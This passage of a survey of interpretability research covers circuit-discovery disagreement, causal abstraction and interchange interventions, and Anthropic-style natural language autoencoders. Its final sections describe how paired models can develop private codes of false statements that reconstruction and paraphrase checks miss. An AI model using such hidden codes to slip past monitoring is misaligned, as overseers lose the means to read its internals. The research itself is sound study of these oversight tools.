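Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing if they examined the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the repeated-name task and varied seven choices: the search method, how parts were removed, the corrupted sentences, the success measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every setting came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contribute most and how many parts are involved.

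Two combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is spread over many parts, mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few parts, mainly in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the statements still differed 59.4% of the time.

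Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Small circuits tended to be in the late layers and large ones in the early layers, so two analysts could both be describing something real at different scales. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers in the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching size. So the search methods do find something, but an auditor would want a much bigger improvement on chance. Mahale tested only one model on one task, and a replication on a Pythia model is planned.

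### Why the two studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are functionally interchangeable, but Mahale argues that the circuits in his study are not, because they get different sentences right. His evidence is that the circuits have a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. This statistic measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

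One reason the two studies conflict is that their circuits differed greatly in quality. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and a third of the circuits had only ten of a possible 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits therefore did about as well as guessing between the two names. Circuits that perform at chance will not get the same sentences right, and they hardly count as rival explanations of how the network succeeds.

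This can't be the whole answer, because kappa stayed below 0.05 for the accurate circuits too. The studies also mean different things by "interchangeable". Mahale's test requires two circuits to make the same mistakes, but circuits that share the main mechanism could still make different mistakes because they leave out different minor parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues give more weight to whether a circuit keeps its accuracy on other inputs and whether the shared connections account for nearly all of the performance.

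They also report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of individual examples. The circuits were right about 88 to 96% of the time, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79 to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, so this agreement isn't evidence against Mahale. The case for interchangeability depends on the transfer tests and the shared core. Running those tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would show how much of the disagreement is real.

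For now, the Pythia result seems the better guide to what happens when a careful researcher repeats one method, while Mahale's seems more relevant when different researchers make their own choices.

### The score depends on how researchers remove parts

All of these results rely on knocking out everything outside the circuit, which can be done in several ways. According to Mahale's summary, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor details of this step. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

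In an experiment on the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added the ones specific to a single band. The same added connections raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points when the missing connections carried signals from corrupted texts, by 14 points when they carried average signals, and by less than half a point when they carried zeros.

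A circuit can look faithful because of connections that are not part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author study, shows how the choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, for the capitals of countries and selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about another country also did almost nothing.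 The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held information about which country the question was about.

### Different neurons, same answer

Yavuz then examined a kind of demonstration published by Goodfire, an interpretability company. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This comparison shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that removing others wouldn't have the same effect.

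To investigate, Yavuz used small models from Alibaba, Meta and Google and questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. He selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they have when the model is asked only for the main character. The answer switched to the intermediate one, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that could each switch the answer. (Yavuz inferred this from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the text they would write.)

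These subsets are compatible explanations, because the effects of single neurons mostly added up, so different groups of neurons could have the same total effect. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model only slightly favoured the original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 in which it strongly favoured it, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. All the results are compatible with the claim that many neurons each push towards the answer, but it would be misleading to say that four particular neurons produce it.

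### When the choice between rivals matters

Some researchers would say that having many incompatible explanations is not a problem. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and it need not be the only one. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

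This reply works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to know how accurately Pythia copies words can use any of the interchangeable circuits. But people usually want an explanation so they can predict untested cases, and rivals that agree on every tested case may disagree on those. The two short rules for the repeated name, for example, disagree once the sentence includes a third person. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the repeated-name circuit can fail systematically on some harmless kinds of input.

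Rival explanations can also match on every possible input and still predict different results when someone changes the network. XOR has only four inputs, and all the perfect circuits handle them correctly. But when exactly one input is 1, the neuron that can be read as NAND or NOR is at its middle activation level, and a researcher could raise it to the top level. If the neuron computes NAND, the output should stay the same, because both levels count as true. If it computes NOR, its value changes from false to true, and the output should change from 1 to 0. Anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know which prediction is right. Similarly, someone who knows only about route A will expect that deleting it will remove a dangerous behaviour, but the network will still produce the behaviour through route B.

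Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to decide between incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different candidate for having one more node. A better test is an input or intervention for which the explanations imply different results. If nobody can find one, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

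## Causal tests, and why a flexible mapping can pass them

A network that outputs the sum of three numbers, a, b and c, may work out a + b, store the result and then add c, or it may store b + c and then add a. Both methods give the right answer for every input, so a researcher can tell which one the network uses only by changing something inside it.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention is a swap whose result the researcher predicts in advance. It needs two inputs, which researchers call the base and the source. Suppose the claim is that a certain place in the network stores a + b, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). The test then has four steps:

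1. Run the network on the source and record the activation at that place.
2. Run the network on the base, but insert the recorded activation at the same place before the run continues.
3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. Its stored value changes from 1 + 2 = 3 to 4 + 5 = 9. It then adds the base's own c and outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the place really stores b + c, the swap changes the stored value from 5 to 12, and the network adds a = 1 and outputs 13. Other contents would mostly give other numbers:

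| What the place stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |
| c alone | 10 |
| a alone, or b alone | 9 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Getting exactly 12 is much better evidence than seeing the output change, which is all that many patching experiments look for. However, the choice of inputs matters. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, storing a + b and storing b + c both lead to 12, so that pair can't separate the two explanations. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

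IIA = number of pairs for which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap ÷ number of pairs tested

On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have the same effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as a general account of what it means for a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, to carry out a computation.

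### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a related test, *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace without affecting the network's behaviour. If a place stores a + b and nothing else that matters, replacing its activation with one from any other input with the same a + b should leave the answer unchanged. For the base (1, 2, 3), the researcher might take the activation from a run on (0, 3, 9), and the answer should still be 6. If the place actually stores b + c, the answer will be 1 + 12 = 13. If the explanation treats part of the network as irrelevant, the researcher can replace that part's activation with one from a random input. Redwood Research tried the method on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a model that checks whether the brackets in a sequence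 balance.

A large drop in performance shows that the explanation, as stated, leaves out something that affects the output. The place may carry more than a + b, or a supposedly irrelevant part may matter, but the test doesn't show which.

A pass shows less, because different explanations can allow the same replacements. "The place stores a + b" and "the place stores 2(a + b)" allow the same ones, so they always get the same score. Vague explanations also pass more easily. If someone claims only that the place stores information about a and b, they may replace its activation only with one from an input that has the same a and b, which also leaves the answer at 6. An explanation on which every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it can't fail. Passing the test therefore shows that the replaced information did not matter on these inputs, but not how the network uses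 the information that remained.

### Letting a program find the variable

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows where in the network to find each variable. In a trained network, the value of a variable such as a + b tends to depend on many neurons at once.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers looked for this algorithm in the network and found no groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate results. But when they rotated the axes of the activation space, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of neuron activations, they found coordinates that did.

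The rotation is an alignment map, a reversible function that translates an activation into new coordinates. To make a swap, the researcher translates the base and source activations and replaces the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's. The researcher then translates the result back into an activation and lets the run continue.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that with the earlier methods, researchers had to choose which alignments to test and could miss the right one. Distributed alignment search avoids this problem by training the map. A program adjusts the map until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, then measures IIA on pairs it did not use for training.

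This is convenient, but the program now chooses the map by how well it does on the same test the explanation has to pass. The network's weights stay fixed while the program searches for a map that makes the algorithm fit, so how much a high score means depends on how many maps the program can choose from. Sun and Toneva note that more than one map may work even for one network and one algorithm.

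### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under five assumptions, there is always a map that gives a perfect match between the network and the algorithm, whichever algorithm the researcher proposes. The match covers all swaps that use values from runs on other inputs, including runs with swaps of their own. The assumptions are:

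- The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer and for every possible output, there is some activation from which the rest of the network would rank that output strictly first.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have one neuron, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
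- The network solves the task, meaning that its top answer is correct for every input.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to those that solve the same task as the network, so the algorithm and the network agree on every ordinary output. For example, the theorem covers both ways of adding three numbers, but it does not imply that a network that adds numbers also multiplies them.

The proof lets the map do the algorithm's computation. In the adding network, no two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input. The map can rewrite the activation so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so there are more real numbers than inputs. The proof then assigns one coordinate to a + b.

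After a swap, this coordinate identifies the source, (4, 5, 7), and the others identify the base, (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so whoever constructs the map can choose which activation it translates back into. The two fingerprints determine the algorithm's answer, 12, and by the third assumption there is an activation from which the rest of the network outputs 12, so the map sends the mixture to that activation. Another map can confirm the rival explanation by sending the same mixture to an activation from which the network outputs 13.

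The map must remain reversible, so no two mixtures can share an activation. This is possible because a small enough change to an activation does not change the top answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

The network doesn't determine whether the answer is 12 or 13, because the map already contains the answers, like the lookup table that fits any set of answers. The map can affect every output except those of ordinary runs, where translating an activation and then translating it back leaves it unchanged. The theorem therefore assumes that the network solves the task by itself.

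Some of the assumptions are idealised. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, but only if the activations are exact real numbers, and computers round them. They also acknowledge that there may be words that some language models can never rank first.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. To test this in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and varied the networks' size to make them more or less flexible.

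The first experiments used a small three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, the IIA of the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then and no longer held the separate results in usable form. With a flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the evidence for that conclusion disappeared. The most flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network with random weights.

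They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the repeated-name task. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible map, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too, although less accurately.

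The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it does not cover these results. In one respect, though, they are a more serious problem for the test. The definition of abstraction that Sutter and colleagues use requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on ordinary runs. By that definition, the repeated-name algorithm is not an abstraction of an untrained model, so the 100% score is wrong. A score of 100% is still possible because IIA is measured on runs with swaps. A swap mixes two inputs, and a flexible map can steer the mixture towards the required answer even if the model would get both original sentences wrong.

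A researcher can catch this kind of error by checking how well the model does the task without any swaps. But that check doesn't help when the model does the task well using a different algorithm, which is the case the theorem covers.

The flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm for comparing pairs stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. Its IIA stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues found that the map could not fit even its training data when there were 1,280,000 examples, but fitted them with over 99% accuracy when there were only 1,000. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but that map was apparently too complicated for the size of reversible network they used. A flexible map therefore does not always produce a high IIA in practice, but the untrained Pythia models show that it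 can do so even when the model has learned nothing.

### The argument about rocks

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if computation requires only some mapping from physical states to program states, almost any object carries out almost any computation. A rock's physical state, for instance, is always changing slightly. Someone could list the states it passes through in a minute and label them as the successive states of a program, and under this labelling the rock has run the program.

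David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to meet stricter conditions. The physical system must be able to go through the right steps for other inputs too, which labels attached afterwards don't show because they cover only what actually happened. The program's state must also have several components, each corresponding to a part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do.

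These conditions rule out the rock, but according to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues have in effect produced a stronger version of the original argument. Their maps give the right results for swaps as well as ordinary runs, and each variable has its own coordinate. One could reject these maps on the grounds that a coordinate in an arbitrary recoding isn't a real part of the network. But if only neurons and groups of neurons count as parts, the network that compares pairs doesn't carry out the natural algorithm either. That seems too strict, since a simple rotation reveals the algorithm.

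Geiger and colleagues largely accept the conclusion. A suitable map lets someone control the network exactly as if it were running the algorithm, so they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the map. They add that this can be true but explain very little. People usually want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't show this. The researchers also stress that the maps were hard to find in practice. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but hardly of the repeated-name task, where flexible maps succeeded with random weights.

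Geiger and colleagues keep the definition, but in a way that makes explanations much harder to verify. On their view, a network that adds a, b and c can implement both "first a + b" and "first b + c". Determining which of these the network really does requires some restriction on which maps are allowed.

### Linear maps and illusory subspaces

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron activations. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps gave much more sensible results than flexible ones. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the repeated-name task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. An eight-layer flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start, although the model began to learn the task only around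 training step 3,000.

Allowing only linear maps may exclude correct explanations, because some networks store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat a list of symbols by storing each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A linear map can't separate the two cleanly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly everyone had been searching with linear methods.

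Linear maps can also confirm explanations that are false. Imagine that the adding network has these three neurons in its last layer:

- Neuron 1 holds a + b + c, and the output is a copy of it.
- Neuron 2 holds a + b − c, and nothing reads it.
- Neuron 3 holds b + c − a, and nothing reads it.

Half the sum of neurons 1 and 2 is a + b, and half their difference is c. A linear map can use these as its coordinates. For the base (1, 2, 3), neurons 1 and 2 hold 6 and 0, so the new coordinates are 3 and 3. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's value, 9, and translating back puts 12 in neuron 1, and the network outputs 12. The swap works for all possible inputs, so IIA is 100%. Yet this layer already holds the finished sum, and the output does not depend on neuron 2. Combining neurons 1 and 3 in the same way confirms the rival explanation, since swapping b + c gives 13. The original test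 could separate the two explanations because it fixed the place in advance, but with a free choice of linear map, both pass.

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda had described a closely related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their case involves two directions in activation space. Movement along the first tracks a feature of the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that ordinary inputs never cause movement along it, although such movement would affect the output. Suppose that two inputs differ by 2 units in the first direction and by 0 in the second, and a researcher swaps their positions along the line halfway between the two directions. This moves each activation by 1 unit along each direction. The output changes as if the researcher had found the feature, but through a pathway that the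 network wasn't using.

In a reply in 2024, Wu and colleagues argued that such cases may be artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. They saw nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that makes use of directions the rest of the network ignores. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, so the division is not one between rival camps.)

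The reply is partly convincing for the adding network. The value a + b can be recovered from the neurons, and the swap controls the output perfectly, so there is no illusion if the claim is only that one can control the network this way. But the network would give the same answers without neuron 2, so an explanation in which the output layer adds c to a stored a + b does not describe what the network does. For verification, that seems more important than whether the swap controls the output.

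*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry to directions that are active in ordinary runs. It describes a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The model also has a direction that separates "man" from "woman". A linear map can tie this direction to the one that controls the verb, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are", as though the model chose the verb form by gender. Here the map links two unrelated concepts, whereas in the dormant case it linked two traces of the same one. The paper reports that distributed alignment search found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

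The false explanation based on gender is easier to expose than the one for the adding network. If the model chose the verb by gender, it would write "are" after "The woman next to the counter" in an ordinary run, and it doesn't. The two explanations of addition predict the same output in every ordinary run, so such runs can't reveal which one is false.

### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against the explanation. The results for Pythia suggest that this complexity is informative. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on the repeated-name task. An eight-layer map worked throughout training, a four-layer map did slightly worse around step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later.

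It is hard to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide, and point out that researchers who use probes have faced the same problem for years. A sufficiently complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. Researchers have proposed limiting what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length, but have not agreed on a solution.

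A penalty also can't correct the mistakes that linear maps allow. The map that finds a + b in the adding network only takes half a sum and half a difference, which is about as simple as a map that combines neurons can be.

It would nevertheless be more informative to report IIA for a range of maps than for one. If an algorithm fits a trained model with a linear map but fits an untrained model only with eight layers, training has changed something relevant. A single score of 100% would hide that difference. (Untrained networks are also useful as null models for many other kinds of explanation.)

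### Trying new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to separate useful explanations from useless ones by testing the map on inputs it hasn't seen, where a map that has only memorised the right answers should fail. Suppose a network compares two pairs of objects by checking whether the objects in each pair are the same, then comparing the results. If one of its variables really means "these two are the same", that variable should also take the correct value for new kinds of objects, such as arrows instead of faces.

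There is some evidence that correct explanations help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle variations of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variation could give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to a procedure they already had.

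In the repeated-name experiments, the flexible maps failed on new inputs only when those inputs were different enough from the training sentences. The maps had scored perfectly on sentences they had not seen in training, so an ordinary held-out test had missed the problem. IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely separate set. They had to think of changing the names, and with a less familiar task, it may not be obvious which change would reveal that a map has memorised something.

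A low score on new inputs is also inconclusive, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the map may have been trained on too few names to fit it well. The researcher can train the map on more varied data and test again, but repeating this until a map succeeds makes the new inputs, in effect, part of the training data.

New inputs can't expose the adding network's false maps, because those maps work for every choice of a, b and c. To reject "first a + b", a researcher has to knock out neuron 2 alone and see that the answers stay the same.

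## Plain-language explanations scored by reconstruction

A swap can test an explanation only if somebody has already written the explanation as an algorithm with named variables. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method that automatically writes explanations in ordinary English. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. If the activation comes back nearly unchanged, the text must contain a lot of information about it, but what the text says could still be false.

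### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both models from copies of the target model. An NLA handles one activation at a time, from one layer in the middle or later part of the network:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
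2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer under study, reads only these passages and outputs an estimate of the activation.
3. The squared distance between the estimate and the original activation is the error that training tries to reduce.

The reconstructor learns to move its estimates closer to the original activations. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely if it led to a small reconstruction error.

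Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

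Training does not work if it starts from plain copies of the target model, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, without the activations, and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. The verbaliser then learned to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned.

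The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective forces an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose.

One of their examples is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. But the text also quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

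### False claims about the input

Invented details like this are called confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split explanations into single claims and check each against the input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. False claims were common, though usually related to the text, and their share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

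*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the input or contradicted it. The explanations were still informative, since a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates more than 96% of the time.

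When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the explanations became less truthful as they became more useful. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which rose with FVE in all three models (correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96). It isn't clear why the share of false claims rose here but stayed flat in the Claude models, because both the models and the judges differed.

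Comparing claims with the input can count a correct claim as an error, because a claim that is false of the text may be true of the activation. An NLA described one passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage did not name. The activation might well have represented the annals, since the passage was about such records. But this can't be checked from the text, and the same reasoning would excuse almost any related error.

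A claim that doesn't reflect the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. To test whether reconstruction can expose false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual claims were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

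They also checked whether the two models, which train together, had developed a hidden code, such as a certain word order that no human reader would notice as a signal. Rewording the text should destroy such a code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. The information therefore seems to be in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording.

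### Starting from false descriptions

The verbaliser learns what an explanation looks like from Claude's guesses about texts, so its later claims may reflect those guesses more than the activations. In the summer of 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this by changing the guesses. They did the work at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, using Anthropic's code on the Qwen2.5-7B model.

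In their mildest experiment, they added Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's summaries. After the warm start, the verbaliser repeated the sentence in every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 12% of training. This makes sense because explanations have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor. In another version, Claude worked praise for Carthage into the summaries, and training removed nearly all of that too.

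False statements proved harder to remove. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. They then compared the resulting NLA with an ordinary one:

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
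|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with falsehoods reached almost the same FVE as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. If true and false descriptions can earn nearly the same score, a high score is little evidence that a description is true.

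A claim is "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it correct about the input text. Zhang and Turner chose the word because nobody had ground truth about the computation, so an implausible claim might still describe the computation correctly.

In the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the last word strongly affects the activation at that point. In a quick side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the passage about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the score. Claude's inventions may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind of invention stood for.

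Zhang and Turner's percentages probably don't carry over to larger models, because Qwen2.5-7B is small and they trained on only 20,000 documents. They put the share of supported claims in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That NLA had an FVE of 0.61, while their own had a higher FVE of 0.70 even though its explanations were far less truthful.

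### Changing one claim at a time

Altering a single claim shows more directly what the score depends on. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did this for 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced each claim with an incompatible one and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the reconstruction then gets worse by more than a set amount. This means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which can still be false.

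The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of their claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related procedure recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at a similar rate, the true share would still be only around 7 or 8%.

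The first model that Dingeto used to write the edits changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. The other edits rewrote too much, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. The published figures use a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Most of the score came from the general subject of the text. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the score, while explanations with their content words blanked out kept 4%. Probes were also poor at detecting specific facts in the activations, and did about three times better on the general subject. So the verbaliser may often add details that the activation doesn't contain, and the score does little to discourage this.

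Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern by using a reconstructor to pick which of several explanations belonged to a given activation. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the reconstructor picked the right explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original in 60.2% of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so this result is compatible with guessing. The experiment shows that the reconstructor barely detects one added falsehood. It had to assume that the original explanation was true, so it doesn't show how many falsehoods were already there.

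### Codes made of false statements

In a second set of experiments, Dingeto trained small transformers on artificial stories, so the true content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Dingeto took an activation from the middle of the story, before Mia does anything else. An NLA described it as "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and added that she goes on to paint.

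This explanation scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" made the reconstruction clearly worse, although all three were false. The network could not have had information about what Mia would do next. Changing "Mia", the one correct detail, made almost no difference. The verbaliser and the reconstructor had evidently learned to use the false words as signals for something else, which Dingeto calls a private code. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

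A paraphrase would not reveal a code of this kind. "Mia is shopping at a market" still contains the market, so the reconstructor can still use it. The paraphrase tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can find codes in the wording, but not codes made of false statements. (Denamganaï also found that a rewrite with the same meaning costs little, and concluded that the pair he studied had no private conventions. The same gap applies.)

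A better test is to give the explanation to a reconstructor that has not previously seen the verbaliser's output. In Dingeto's experiments, using such a reconstructor reduced the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the original reconstructor had been more sensitive to all claims, true claims would have lost their effect too.

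There is less reason to suspect such codes in the released NLA for Qwen. A code word is a false claim that the reconstruction depends on, and the audit found few claims, true or false, that the reconstruction depended on. The audit had low sensitivity, however, so it may have missed some.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is inherent in the reconstruction test. For example, an explanation might have two clauses. One identifies the activation by where it occurs, which is on apologetic words such as "sorry". The other characterises what the activation does in the model, which is to make bad news sound gentler.

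The reconstructor needs only enough information to find the right point in activation space. If the clause about apologetic words is enough, the clause about bad news can be missing or wrong without affecting the score. Someone could replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might not change. If it did change, the change would depend on how far the new wording shifted the reconstruction, not on whether the claim was true.

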